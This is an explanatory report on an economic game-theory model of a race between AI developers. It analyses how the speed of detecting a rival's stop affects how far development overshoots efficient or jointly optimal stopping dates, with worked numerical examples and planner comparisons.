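# Can monitoring of frontier AI development cap how far a competitive race overshoots the socially efficient stopping time?

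## How can a race carry AI development past the point where it should stop?

In an AI race, rival developers, whether companies or states, push for more capable systems because they lose money or power if they fall behind. If more capable systems also bring a growing risk of catastrophe, there may be a point after which every developer would be better off if all of them stopped. Whether they stop, and how far they go if they don't, is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Monitoring matters because a developer's willingness to stop depends on what it and its rivals can find out.

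Some of the people running the race have described it in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reports that he replied "I think so", but added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Hassabis appeared at another Davos session with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis wished for a slightly slower pace, which "would require some coordination", and Amodei wished the world had five to ten years before AI matched people at everything, though he expected it to take one or two. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow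 down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries, by which he meant China, were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. He felt "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between the two of them.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, is the central paper on this subject and opens with those remarks. It quotes Amodei as saying of a pause, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Shakeel Hashim had credited him with the same words in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The attribution is probably wrong. The Forum's transcript and the one attached to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both list Hassabis as the speaker, agreeing with the moderator that everyone should hope the technology takes longer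 to arrive. This matters little, since Amodei had expressed the same wish a few minutes earlier.

The wish to slow down has since spread. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found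 rare agreement on safety*, found that the proposals on offer all depended on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. Amodei's plan, the most detailed, would place outside evaluators inside each frontier lab, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to that, while some other tech leaders bristled at the idea that they could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

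Several developers would like to slow down, but each hesitates to go first. Fudenberg and Koh ask what rational firms in that position would do.

### Two firms and one disaster

Fudenberg and Koh's game has two firms that start at date zero with the same technology and advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. Each firm decides only when to stop, and it cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding the teams, infrastructure and organisation that a firm gives up when it abandons development. Stopping permanently is still far more drastic than the slower pace that lab leaders have endorsed.

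Because firms develop technology at a fixed speed, its level can be measured in years. A firm at level 3 has spent three years developing. If it stops there and its rival continues to level 5 before stopping, the first firm stays two years behind permanently. The frontier is the level of the more advanced firm.

A firm that stops development still sells what it has built. Its flow payoff (profit per unit of time) rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so its profit shrinks for as long as the rival continues. In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a prize according to their relative technology. Each gets half when they are level, and with a moderate setting for how much a lead matters, a firm one unit ahead gets about 73%.

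Advancing the technology also risks a disaster that would reduce both firms' profits to zero forever. Fudenberg and Koh suggest imagining that disaster strikes once technology reaches some unknown threshold. Their examples are an AI system that rapidly improves itself until people lose control of it, and one that enables bad actors to build a deadly synthetic pathogen. The threshold explains why only advances at the frontier add risk, since a trailing firm is developing technology that the leader has already shown to be safe. It also explains why the danger disappears once both firms have stopped. By the same logic, existing systems are harmless however people use them, which is an optimistic assumption.

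The hazard rate, λ, measures this danger as the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. A constant hazard rate of 1 a year gives a 63% chance of disaster within the year, not 100%, because the rate applies at each moment only to the cases that have survived until then. The chance of getting through the year is e⁻¹, or 37%. At low rates, the annual chance of disaster is close to the hazard rate, so a rate of 0.1 a year gives a chance of 9.5%. In the game, λ depends on the frontier and never falls as the frontier advances.

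Firms also discount future profits, valuing them less the later they come. At a discount rate r of 0.1 a year, a profit one year away is worth about 90% of the same profit today, and a safe profit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/r, or 10.

In symbols, let τ₁ and τ₂ be the dates at which the firms stop. At date s, firm 1 has reached level min(s, τ₁), which is s while it is still developing and τ₁ afterwards. Write π for the flow payoff, with the firm's own technology first and its rival's second, and Λ(s) for all the hazard that has built up by date s. The payoff to firm 1 is then

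U₁ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) · π(min(s, τ₁), min(s, τ₂)) ds

The integral adds up profits over all dates, discounting those at date s by e^(−rs) for the wait and by e^(−Λ(s)) for the chance that disaster has come first. Λ(s) grows until both firms have stopped, then stays constant. A firm that stops first therefore remains in danger until its rival stops too.

This formula includes only profits. It counts a disaster that killed millions of people only as a loss of the firm's future earnings, and it leaves out any benefit the public gets from the technology beyond what it pays for.

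### Why a firm may stop only if its rival does

A made-up example shows how the incentives change as the technology grows more dangerous. Two firms are level, and each earns 1 a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 10% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at the same rate, and the discount rate is also 10%. The hazard rate is constant, at 0.05 a year in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The table gives the value today of one firm's future profits.

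| From today on | Hazard rate 0.05 | Hazard rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops, the firm carries on for good | 20 | 5 |
| Both carry on for good | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| The firm stops, the rival carries on for good | 4 | 2.5 |

Each value is 1 divided by the net rate at which expected, discounted profits shrink. If both firms continue at the higher hazard, growth and erosion cancel out, so the net rate is 0.1 for discounting plus 0.2 for the hazard, and the value is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A firm that stops alone loses its growth but still suffers the erosion, so its value is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

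At the lower hazard, the firm does better by carrying on whatever its rival does. It gets 20 rather than 10 if the rival stops, and 6.7 rather than 4 if the rival carries on. Yet both firms would be better off if both stopped, because each would get 10 instead of 6.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the labs' situation. Telling a firm that its rival has stopped would not help here, because the firm would see a chance to gain by carrying on.

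At the higher hazard, a firm's best choice depends on its rival. The firm prefers to stop if the rival has stopped, since a payoff of 10 beats 5. If the rival is going to continue, the firm prefers to continue too, since 3.3 beats 2.5. In that case the danger remains whether or not the firm stops, and stopping would also lose it ground. Both firms therefore want the race to end, but neither wants to stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a problem of coordination, whereas the problem at the earlier stage was one of competition.

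To predict what happens, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each firm, covering every situation that could arise. At no point can either firm gain by departing from its plan while the other keeps to its own. This condition rules out bluffs, such as a threat to race forever that a firm would drop when the time came to carry it out. If neither firm could ever see whether the other had stopped, the game in the right-hand column would have at least two equilibria, one in which both firms stop immediately and one in which both race until disaster comes. The numbers don't determine which one occurs, so a guarantee about how far the race goes has to hold in every equilibrium.

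Firms can escape the equilibrium of endless racing if each finds out soon enough that the other has stopped. Suppose, at the higher hazard, that one firm stops and the other races until it finds out, then stops too. If the delay is one month, the firm that stopped first gets 9.8, nearly as much as if both had stopped together and almost three times the 3.3 from endless racing. It gets 7.5 if the delay is one year and 2.6 if it is ten years, and the break-even delay is about five and a half years. At longer delays, a firm that expects its rival to race until news of a stop arrives will race as well.

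Even a short delay gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. With the one-year delay, the firm that stops second gets 9.1 and the firm that stops first gets 7.5, because the second gains ground on the first during that year. While both wait, the frontier keeps advancing. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition.

In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the delay is random. News of a stop arrives at a detection rate ω, so the average delay, called the detection lag, is 1/ω. For example, a rate of 12 a year means an average lag of one month. A developer that receives the news knows for certain that its rival has stopped, but not when. Before the news arrives, it can't tell whether the rival is still developing or has already stopped.

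### Where the overshoot begins

Overshoot is how far the frontier advances past a benchmark date, so its size depends on the benchmark. The socially efficient stopping date is the one a planner would choose after also counting the gains and losses of everyone outside the firms. The best common stopping date is the shared date that maximises the firms' profits, counting the harm each does to the other. The frozen-rival ceiling, τR, is the date at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stay where it is.

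That belief is too optimistic for a firm whose rival is still developing, and it leaves out the harm that the firm's own progress does to the rival. Both errors favour continuing, so the ceiling comes later than the best common date. In the made-up example, a firm reaches the ceiling when the hazard rate rises to 0.1, the rate at which its own progress raises its profit. The firms face the prisoner's dilemma in the left-hand column while the hazard rate is below 0.1, and the coordination problem in the right-hand column once it is above. The socially efficient date may come well before both the ceiling and the best common date if a disaster would kill people who own no shares in either firm, or later than the best common date if the public gains enough from further progress.

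By Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, if detection is fast enough, and profits and risk behave suitably at later dates, the frontier passes the frozen-rival ceiling, τR, by an expected amount at most proportional to the detection lag. The theorem does not limit any gap between the socially efficient date and τR, however fast detection is.

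## How far past the efficient date do rivals go when they see everything?

Suppose each firm learns that its rival has stopped at the instant it happens. Economists call this perfect monitoring, and no inspection scheme or intelligence service could do better. Any overshoot that remains in this case is not caused by delayed information, so faster monitoring cannot remove it.

### When a firm stops on its own

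It helps to start with a simpler decision. Two firms have reached the same level, one of them has stopped for good, and the other is deciding whether to go on. If it stops now, it earns its current flow payoff π forever, which is worth π/r today. Suppose instead that it develops for a short extra time dt and then stops. It collects π·dt in the meantime. Its flow payoff grows by the proportion α·dt, where α is the own-scaling gain, the proportional rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. With probability λ·dt it loses everything, and waiting for its later profits costs it the proportion r·dt. Altogether, going on and then stopping is worth

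π·dt + (π/r)·(1 + α·dt − λ·dt − r·dt) = π/r + (π/r)·(α − λ)·dt

The discount rate drops out of the final bracket because the profit earned during the wait exactly offsets the effect of discounting. The firm gains by continuing while its own-scaling gain α exceeds the hazard rate λ, and it should stop once λ reaches α. Its patience doesn't affect the stopping date, since it is weighing a permanent rise in profit against a permanent loss of profit.

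The frozen-rival ceiling, τR, is the first date at which two firms that are level with each other reach that point. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α − λ falls as a firm pulls ahead of a stationary rival, so once a firm passes that point, continuing never becomes worthwhile again. Real rivals do not share the mistaken belief that defines the ceiling, so showing that they would stop by τR requires a separate argument.

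### Why no equilibrium passes the ceiling

Proposition 1 of *Racing to Ruin* holds that the frontier never passes τR in any equilibrium under perfect monitoring. The proof works backwards from the ceiling.

If one firm has stopped at or before τR, a rival still developing at τR stops at once. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own-scaling gain never falls when its rival's technology rises, so a firm whose rival is behind has no more to gain from progress than a firm whose rival is level with it. For level firms, the hazard is at least as large as the gain at τR and exceeds it afterwards.

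Suppose that both firms are still developing at τR and that, in some equilibrium, firm 1 may go further. If firm 1 stopped at τR instead, firm 2 would see this immediately and, as the lone developer at the ceiling, stop too. Firm 1 would then earn the safe profits of two equally advanced firms forever. If firm 1 went further, it would do worse than this even in the best case, where firm 2's technology stays put and the danger ends when firm 1 stops. Firm 1 therefore gains by departing from its plan, so the plan cannot be part of an equilibrium.

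Throughout the race, a firm would have been wrong to believe that its rival would stay where it was, but at the ceiling it can make that belief true by stopping. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it, and that each of them can count on the remaining firms in the same way, down to the last one, which prefers to stop anyway. This requires rivals to see the stop immediately, and if news takes time, the frontier can pass τR.

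Under Proposition 2, the frontier always reaches at least the date at which a monopolist would stop, where a monopolist is a firm whose rival never got beyond level zero. When the last active firm considers stopping, its rival is level with it or behind, but no further behind than the monopolist's rival. Its own-scaling gain is therefore at least as large as the monopolist's, so it has at least as much reason to continue. The two firms also can't stop together before the monopolist's date, because each would gain by continuing a little longer after the other stopped.

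Fudenberg and Koh extend that last argument to every date before the ceiling. In any equilibrium, either both firms stop together at τR, or one stops earlier and the other continues alone until a later date that is still before τR (Proposition 4).

### The date the firms would choose together

Suppose the two firms could sign a binding agreement to stop on the same day. The sum above needs one change. If both develop for an extra dt, each firm's profit rises by α·dt from its own progress and falls by β·dt from its rival's, where β is the erosion rate. Each gains

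(π/r)·(α − β − λ)·dt

from the delay. The best common stopping date comes when this reaches zero, at λ = α − β. A lone firm would wait until λ = α. Since the hazard rises with the frontier, the common date is the earlier of the two.

The two rules differ by β, the profit that each firm takes from the other and ignores when it decides alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's contest for a shared prize shows how large β can be. If a one-year lead is worth about 73% of the prize, and the prize grows at 30% a year with the winner's technology, a firm level with its rival has an own-scaling gain of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a bigger prize and 0.5 from a bigger share. When both firms advance together, their shares stay at one half, so only the 0.3 remains. If the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year, then by their formulas the monopolist's floor is about 1.9 years and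 the ceiling is about 3.5. The best common date, when the hazard reaches 0.3, is about 1.0 years. Every equilibrium in this contest therefore goes at least 0.9 years past the date the firms would have chosen together.

A more winner-take-all contest widens the gap. It raises the ceiling, because a firm level with its rival has more to gain from edging ahead, but leaves the best common date unchanged. In the steepest contests the firms may not reach the ceiling, since one drops out early and the other finishes alone, but the frontier still reaches the floor. Under other kinds of competition, the floor can come before the best common date if a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress much more valuable. Even then, Proposition 4 rules out the outcome the firms would like, in which both stop together on the best common date.

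Perfect monitoring does not get rivals to stop at the efficient date. At the best common date the hazard is still below α, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that sees its rival stop only has a reason to carry on. Amodei's complaint at Davos that an enforceable agreement is hard to get fits this part of the race well, because the firms need enforcement and faster news cannot replace it. The threat of resuming development might support an earlier stop if firms could restart, but in Fudenberg and Koh's game they cannot.

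### A worked example

The next figures are this report's own calculation, using Fudenberg and Koh's form of the profit function. Each firm's flow payoff is exp(0.5·own − 0.25·rival), so α is 0.5 and β is 0.25 at every level of technology. The hazard rate is 0.2·exp(0.4t), which starts at 0.2 a year and rises by about half each year.

The ceiling is the date at which the hazard reaches 0.5, which is ln(2.5)/0.4, or 2.29 years. The best common date is when the hazard reaches 0.25, which is ln(1.25)/0.4, or 0.56 years. A firm's gain from its own scaling does not depend on its rival here, so the monopolist's floor equals the ceiling. Both firms therefore stop at 2.29 years in every equilibrium, 1.73 years past the best common date.

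The hazard that builds up over those 1.73 years is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.4, or 0.625. An industry that has survived to the best common date therefore faces a 1 − e^(−0.625) chance of disaster, or about 46%. All of that risk arises even though monitoring is perfect and the firms are rational and know that their rivals are too.

If a firm's profit is 1 a year at the best common date and the discount rate is 10%, its position at that date is as follows.

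| From 0.56 years on | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| The rival stops at once, the firm carries on to 2.29 | 12.6 |
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| Both carry on to 2.29 | 8.4 |
| The firm stops at once, the rival carries on to 2.29 | 4 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and racing to the ceiling leaves both firms 16% poorer than if both had stopped. The loss is no larger, despite a 46% chance of losing everything, because firms that survive to the ceiling earn profits about 54% higher than at the best common date. People with no stake in the firms face the same 46% chance without the higher profits to compensate.

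The risk added in the gap depends heavily on how quickly the hazard grows. With profits and hazards of this form, the hazard that builds up between the two dates equals the erosion rate divided by the hazard's growth rate, provided that the best common date comes after the start. It does not depend on α or on how dangerous the technology was at first. If the hazard grew at 20% a year instead of 40%, the chance of disaster over the gap would be 71%. At 80% a year it would be 27%. A slow-growing hazard does more harm here than a fast-growing one because the firms spend longer in the range where continuing is profitable for each firm but harmful to them as a group.

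One possible objection is that the firms might do better still by having one of them stop early while the other goes on. The danger depends only on the frontier, so a single developer creates as much of it as two, and its profits would not suffer from a rival's progress. Here this doesn't work. If one firm has stopped and the other leads it by d years, the leader's progress raises their combined profit at the rate

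(0.5·e^(0.75d) − 0.25) / (e^(0.75d) + 1)

This rate is 0.125 when the firms are level and approaches 0.5 only as the lead becomes very long. The hazard starts at 0.2, keeps rising, and exceeds this rate by at least 0.039 at every lead. However early one firm stops, their combined profits fall if the other continues, so stopping together at 0.56 is also the best of all plans for those profits. But with a much lower starting hazard, such as 0.01, the pair would earn more if one firm stayed at level zero and the other developed alone, though the idle firm would presumably want to be paid for it.

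### Counting everyone else

The best common date is the one a cartel would pick. A planner also counts what everyone else gains and loses.

Let w be the total yearly benefit that the technology brings to everyone, including the firms' profits, and let w′ be the rate at which progress raises it. Let X be the loss that a disaster would inflict on top of ending w, such as the value of the lives lost. Developing for an extra dt adds (w′/r)·dt to the value of future benefits. It also brings a probability λ·dt of losing both w/r and X. The two balance when

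w′/w = λ·(1 + rX/w)

The socially efficient stopping date is the date at which this condition holds. If w is just the firms' combined profits and X is zero, the condition reduces to λ = α − β, which determines the best common date.

Outside losses bring the efficient date forward. In the worked example, if X is only a quarter of the two firms' combined value at the start, the efficient date is zero and development should never begin. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts the value of a life at about $10 million, based on typical US figures. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, a quarter of the value of two firms worth $40 trillion together. For the catastrophes that Fudenberg and Koh have in mind, X would be far larger.

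Benefits that firms do not capture have the opposite effect. Some of the profit that rivals take from each other reaches customers as lower prices or better products, so the public does not lose it. As a result, w grows faster than combined profits. A higher w also makes any given X smaller in proportion. If X were zero and the public benefit grew at 60% a year, the efficient date in the example would be 2.75 years, and firms that stopped at the ceiling would have stopped almost half a year too soon. Without outside losses, stopping at the ceiling is too soon only if public benefits are still growing faster than α when the firms reach it. With an outside loss, the benefits must be growing faster still. Some technologies may well meet that condition, but it is much harder to believe that a technology whose failure could kill a large share of humanity would.

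Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out the trade-off for humanity as a whole, without any race. Using an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and causes human extinction with probability δ. Jones finds it best to continue until v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, equals g/δ. In the United States today v is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. This is the planner's rule with X = 0. Jones measures benefits as human wellbeing, which falls to zero if everyone dies, so w already includes the loss of life.

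As people grow richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The best stopping point depends heavily on how fast v rises. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so it is worth continuing until v reaches 10. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years and leaves people 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, where the logarithm has 1), it is best to stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, it is best not to start in either case. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", and a planner would need to know them to within a factor of two.

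Jones uses a second model to calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. With the coefficient at 2, that risk is 4.9% if AI brings growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption at once. Infinite consumption adds so little because wellbeing has an upper limit at this coefficient. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that if the coefficient is above 1 and the extinction hazard levels off as consumption grows, a planner tolerates very little of that hazard, however much AI speeds up growth.

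Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the acceptable one-off risk in Jones's model would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A longer life offsets a risk of death directly, and its value doesn't fade as consumption rises. Longer lives are probably the strongest argument for a late socially efficient date. Even so, 29% is well below the 46% that the race adds in the worked example, although both numbers rest on invented inputs. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than these figures allow.

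### When standing still is dangerous too

Jones assumes that the danger ends when development stops, and so do Fudenberg and Koh. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimises the risk of existential catastrophe is typically positive and may easily be high.

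They distinguish two kinds of danger. Transition risk comes from advancing the technology and ends when the advance does, while state risk comes from having the technology and lasts as long as the world remains at that level. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that if the world stopped at a level with a constant hazard of δ a year, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−δt), which falls to zero as t grows. A long future is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, which can't happen if the world stays at that level. They also imagine a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

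Progress can lower state risk by bringing protective technologies, such as vaccines, and by making people richer, since richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Under a sensible planner, the hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. Faster progress along that path shortens the time spent at dangerous levels.

The blog 2PM took this as a case against slowing down at all. Its post *Strategy* (2026) concludes that slowing progress usually raises the total probability of civilisational failure. The post also quotes a more guarded passage from the new version, where permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether, and faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Another important limit is that the basic result in the 2024 version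 covers only a balanced acceleration of all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say there that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. When two AI firms stop pushing the frontier, the rest of science can still advance, so the objection applies to them only to the extent that the world needs more advanced AI to become safer.

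Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. The state hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and the step hazard comes from training a stronger one. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts but leaves the state hazard in place. Slowing down without stopping adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because developers still have to take the same steps. In Gan's model, slowing down can still reduce risk if the extra months are spent on safety research that makes every later model less dangerous.

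The stopping rules need only a small correction to allow for state risk. Let μ be the yearly hazard that remains after both firms stop, and μ′ the rate at which further progress changes it. Stopping is then worth π/(r + μ) instead of π/r, and the same calculation as before gives

- λ = α − μ′/(r + μ) for the firm that treats its rival as frozen
- λ = α − β − μ′/(r + μ) for the two firms together

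where λ now covers only the extra danger of advancing. A leftover danger that stays the same at every level of technology changes neither date. What matters is whether further progress makes it better or worse. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, μ is 0.05 and each year of progress cuts μ by 0.03. In the worked example, the hazard at which the firms would jointly stop then rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the hazard at the ceiling rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If progress raised μ by 0.03 instead, the two thresholds would fall to 0.05 and 0.3, and the firms would do best together by never starting. The thresholds remain 0.25 apart in both cases, because neither firm counts the profit it takes from the other.

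## What does a delay in detection change?

Under perfect monitoring, the race ends by the frozen-rival ceiling because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is delayed, the firm is immediately at a disadvantage from stopping first, and it benefits from its rival stopping only later, if no disaster happens before then. It may then do better to keep developing, even when the danger is so high that both firms want the race to end.

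### What a firm can learn from silence

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival learns of a stop after a random, exponentially distributed delay, so the chance that it learns in the next week is the same however long the stop has gone unnoticed. If the average delay is one month, a firm that stopped half a year ago without its rival noticing still expects to wait another month. The model has no false alarms, so a firm can't trick its rival by pretending to stop.

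A delay in detection makes silence harder to interpret, because a rival may have stopped but not yet been detected. Suppose a firm thinks its rival either stopped on a particular day or will never stop, with equal probability. If detection takes a month on average, one month of silence after that day lowers the probability that the rival has stopped from 50% to 27%, and three months lower it to 5%, but it never reaches zero. The absence of a disaster doesn't help the firm tell whether its rival has stopped, because the firm's own development keeps the frontier moving and the hazard is the same either way.

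The firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when, so it can't tell how large its own lead is. Before the ceiling, the size of the lead affects how much longer the firm should continue, but after the ceiling it makes no difference, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that once the hazard reaches the own-scaling gain of two level firms, it never drops below that gain again. A firm that learns of the stop after the ceiling therefore stops at once, whatever it believes about when its rival stopped.

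### The cost of stopping first

A firm that stops first after the ceiling loses profit to its rival and stays exposed to the hazard until the rival hears the news. The hazard then ends, but the firm's profit stays at its reduced level forever.

Fudenberg and Koh measure a firm's incentive to stop by comparing two payoffs. The race value is what the firm expects to earn if both firms race forever. The stop value is what it expects to earn if it stops now and its rival races until it learns of the stop. The stop value is a cautious estimate, since the rival might stop before then.

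The stop value rises with the detection rate, because earlier news means less erosion and less time in danger. Beyond the ceiling, the stop value is lower than the race value if news never arrives and higher if news arrives instantly. At some detection rate in between, the two values are equal.

Fudenberg and Koh find that rate exactly in an example where a firm's own progress always raises its profit at the rate α, its rival's progress always lowers it at the rate β, and the hazard λ is constant and greater than α. The ceiling is then at date zero, so the example describes a race that is already past it. For a firm that now earns 1 a year,

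race value = 1 / (r + λ − α + β)

stop value = (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

The race value is again 1 divided by the net rate at which expected, discounted profits shrink. The stop value has no α, because a firm that has stopped makes no more progress. While it waits, it earns its yearly profit and has a chance ω per year of moving to a safe position worth 1/r per unit of its remaining profit. The rate ω is also in the denominator, because the wait ends when the news arrives.

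### When racing forever is an equilibrium

The two values are equal at the threshold detection rate

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β)

If detection is slower than this, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. Proposition 8 of *Racing to Ruin* proves the result for the general game, where profits and hazards can change over time. In that game, ω̄ is the detection rate below which a firm can't profit by stopping alone at any date.

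Suppose each firm plans to race until it hears that the other has stopped, and one of them considers stopping next year instead. From that date on, it would get the stop value in place of the race value. Stopping next year is thus worth today's race value plus next year's difference, the stop value minus the race value, reduced for discounting and for the chance of disaster in the meantime. Below the threshold, that difference is zero or negative at every date, so the firm never has a reason to stop. The same is true of its rival, so neither firm stops or hears that the other has, and with a constant hazard disaster is certain to come eventually.

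In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical version, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. A firm that earns 1 a year gets 1.18 from racing forever and 0.74 from a stop that its rival never discovers. If both stop together, it gets 10. The threshold is 1/15. Fudenberg and Koh don't attach a unit of time to these figures, but if r is a yearly discount rate of 10%, the average lag at the threshold is 15 years. (The numbers break a side condition stated in the paper, that r should exceed α − β. The formulas need only r + λ to exceed it, so the results stand.)

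A fifteen-year delay seems very long for a technology with a hazard rate of 1 a year. At the threshold, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of hearing the news before a disaster. A firm may still accept those odds because racing is worth so much less to it than safety.

A stop can therefore be worthwhile for a firm and still leave everyone in great danger, because a detection system that only just passes the threshold provides very little safety. If one firm stops and the other races until it finds out, the chance that disaster comes first is 94% with an average lag of 15 years, 50% with a lag of one year and 8% with a lag of one month.

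The threshold is also longer with an exponentially distributed lag than it would be with a predictable one. If the lag in this example were fixed, the longest lag at which stopping first was worthwhile would be about 2.3 years, not 15. A random lag with an average of 15 years has a 14% chance of ending within 2.3 years, and those early detections provide most of the benefit of stopping. Very long lags do little extra harm, since disaster has almost certainly happened by then anyway. In real monitoring, some delays have a minimum length. If outsiders could learn nothing about a lab's work until its next product release, for example, the average lag would understate the problem.

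Proposition 8 describes the worst equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh point out that other equilibria, in which both firms stop in finite time, still exist below the threshold. In the numerical example, stopping together at the start is an equilibrium at any detection rate, even zero. A firm that expects its rival to stop at the start gets 10 if it does the same and only 1.67 if it continues alone forever. Continuing for a shorter time would also lower its payoff, because the hazard exceeds its own-scaling gain.

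Faster detection removes the equilibrium of endless racing. Proposition 13, in the paper's online appendix, shows that in the constant-hazard example, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium above the threshold, unless disaster comes first. Suppose instead that there were some chance of both racing forever. As time passed without news, a firm still racing would think it less and less likely that its rival was about to stop of its own accord. Eventually it would be choosing between stopping alone and racing forever. Above the threshold, stopping alone is worth more, so the firm would stop, which contradicts the assumption.

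The exact threshold holds only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rose without limit, as in the earlier worked example with a ceiling of 2.29 years, ω̄ would be zero. This is because at some late date both values would be tiny, and even a small chance of the rival hearing in time would outweigh the lost ground. But with very slow detection, that date would come so late that disaster would probably have happened first, so avoiding the equilibrium of endless racing would help little.

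### Why greater danger makes stopping easier

The next table changes one number at a time in Fudenberg and Koh's example and applies their formula for the threshold.

| Change to the example | Longest average lag at which stopping first pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| Own-scaling gain α rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.7 years |
| Discount rate r rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 7.5 years |
| Erosion β rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 years |
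| Hazard rate λ rises from 1 to 2 | 35 years |

A higher own-scaling gain makes racing more attractive without benefiting a firm that has stopped, so the firm needs faster news before it will stop. A more impatient firm also needs faster news. The main reward for stopping is a long stream of safe profits, and doubling the discount rate cuts the value of that stream from 10 to 5. The value of racing hardly changes, because the hazard already makes distant profits unlikely.

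Stronger erosion makes stopping first more attractive relative to racing, even though a firm that stops loses profit to its rival while it waits. It reduces the race value by more than the stop value, because a firm that races suffers erosion forever, while a firm that stops suffers it only until the rival finds out.

The hazard rate works the same way. With an average detection lag of 15 years, doubling the hazard rate to 2 a year cuts the value of racing by 54% and the value of stopping by 41%, so stopping first goes from break-even to clearly advantageous. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that more dangerous technologies make cooperation easier to sustain.

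That conclusion is about incentives and doesn't mean that the outcome is safer. With an average lag of one year, doubling the hazard raises the chance of disaster before the rival finds out, from 50% to 67%. The incentives also depend on the firms recognising the danger. If both believed that the hazard was 0.6 instead of 1, the longest workable lag would fall from 15 years to 7. If they believed it was below 0.5, they would think they were still in the prisoner's dilemma, and faster monitoring would not persuade either to stop first.

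### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Above the threshold, a firm would rather stop alone than race forever, but it would still prefer that its rival stop first. The table below gives the value of each role in the numerical example when one firm has just stopped and the other has not yet detected it.

| Average lag | Stopping first | Stopping on news of the rival's stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
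| One year | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
| One month | 9.06 | 9.60 | 0.54 |
| One week | 9.77 | 9.90 | 0.14 |

The last column is the prize for outlasting the rival. When detection is fast, it is approximately

(α + β) / (rω)

During an average lag of 1/ω, the firm that is still developing raises its own profit at the rate α, while its progress lowers the other firm's profit at the rate β. This creates a gap in yearly profit of about (α + β)/ω. Because the gap lasts forever, its present value is about (α + β)/(ωr). This approximation leaves out the hazard because both firms face it equally during the lag. For a lag of one week, it gives 0.144, close to the exact 0.139. For a lag of one year, it gives 7.5, which is far too high because it ignores the large chance that disaster comes before either firm can profit from its position.

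The contest over this prize is a war of attrition, an idea from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) studied animal contests without physical contact, in which the animal that continues longer wins. Both animals lose the time they spend, and only the winner gets the prize.

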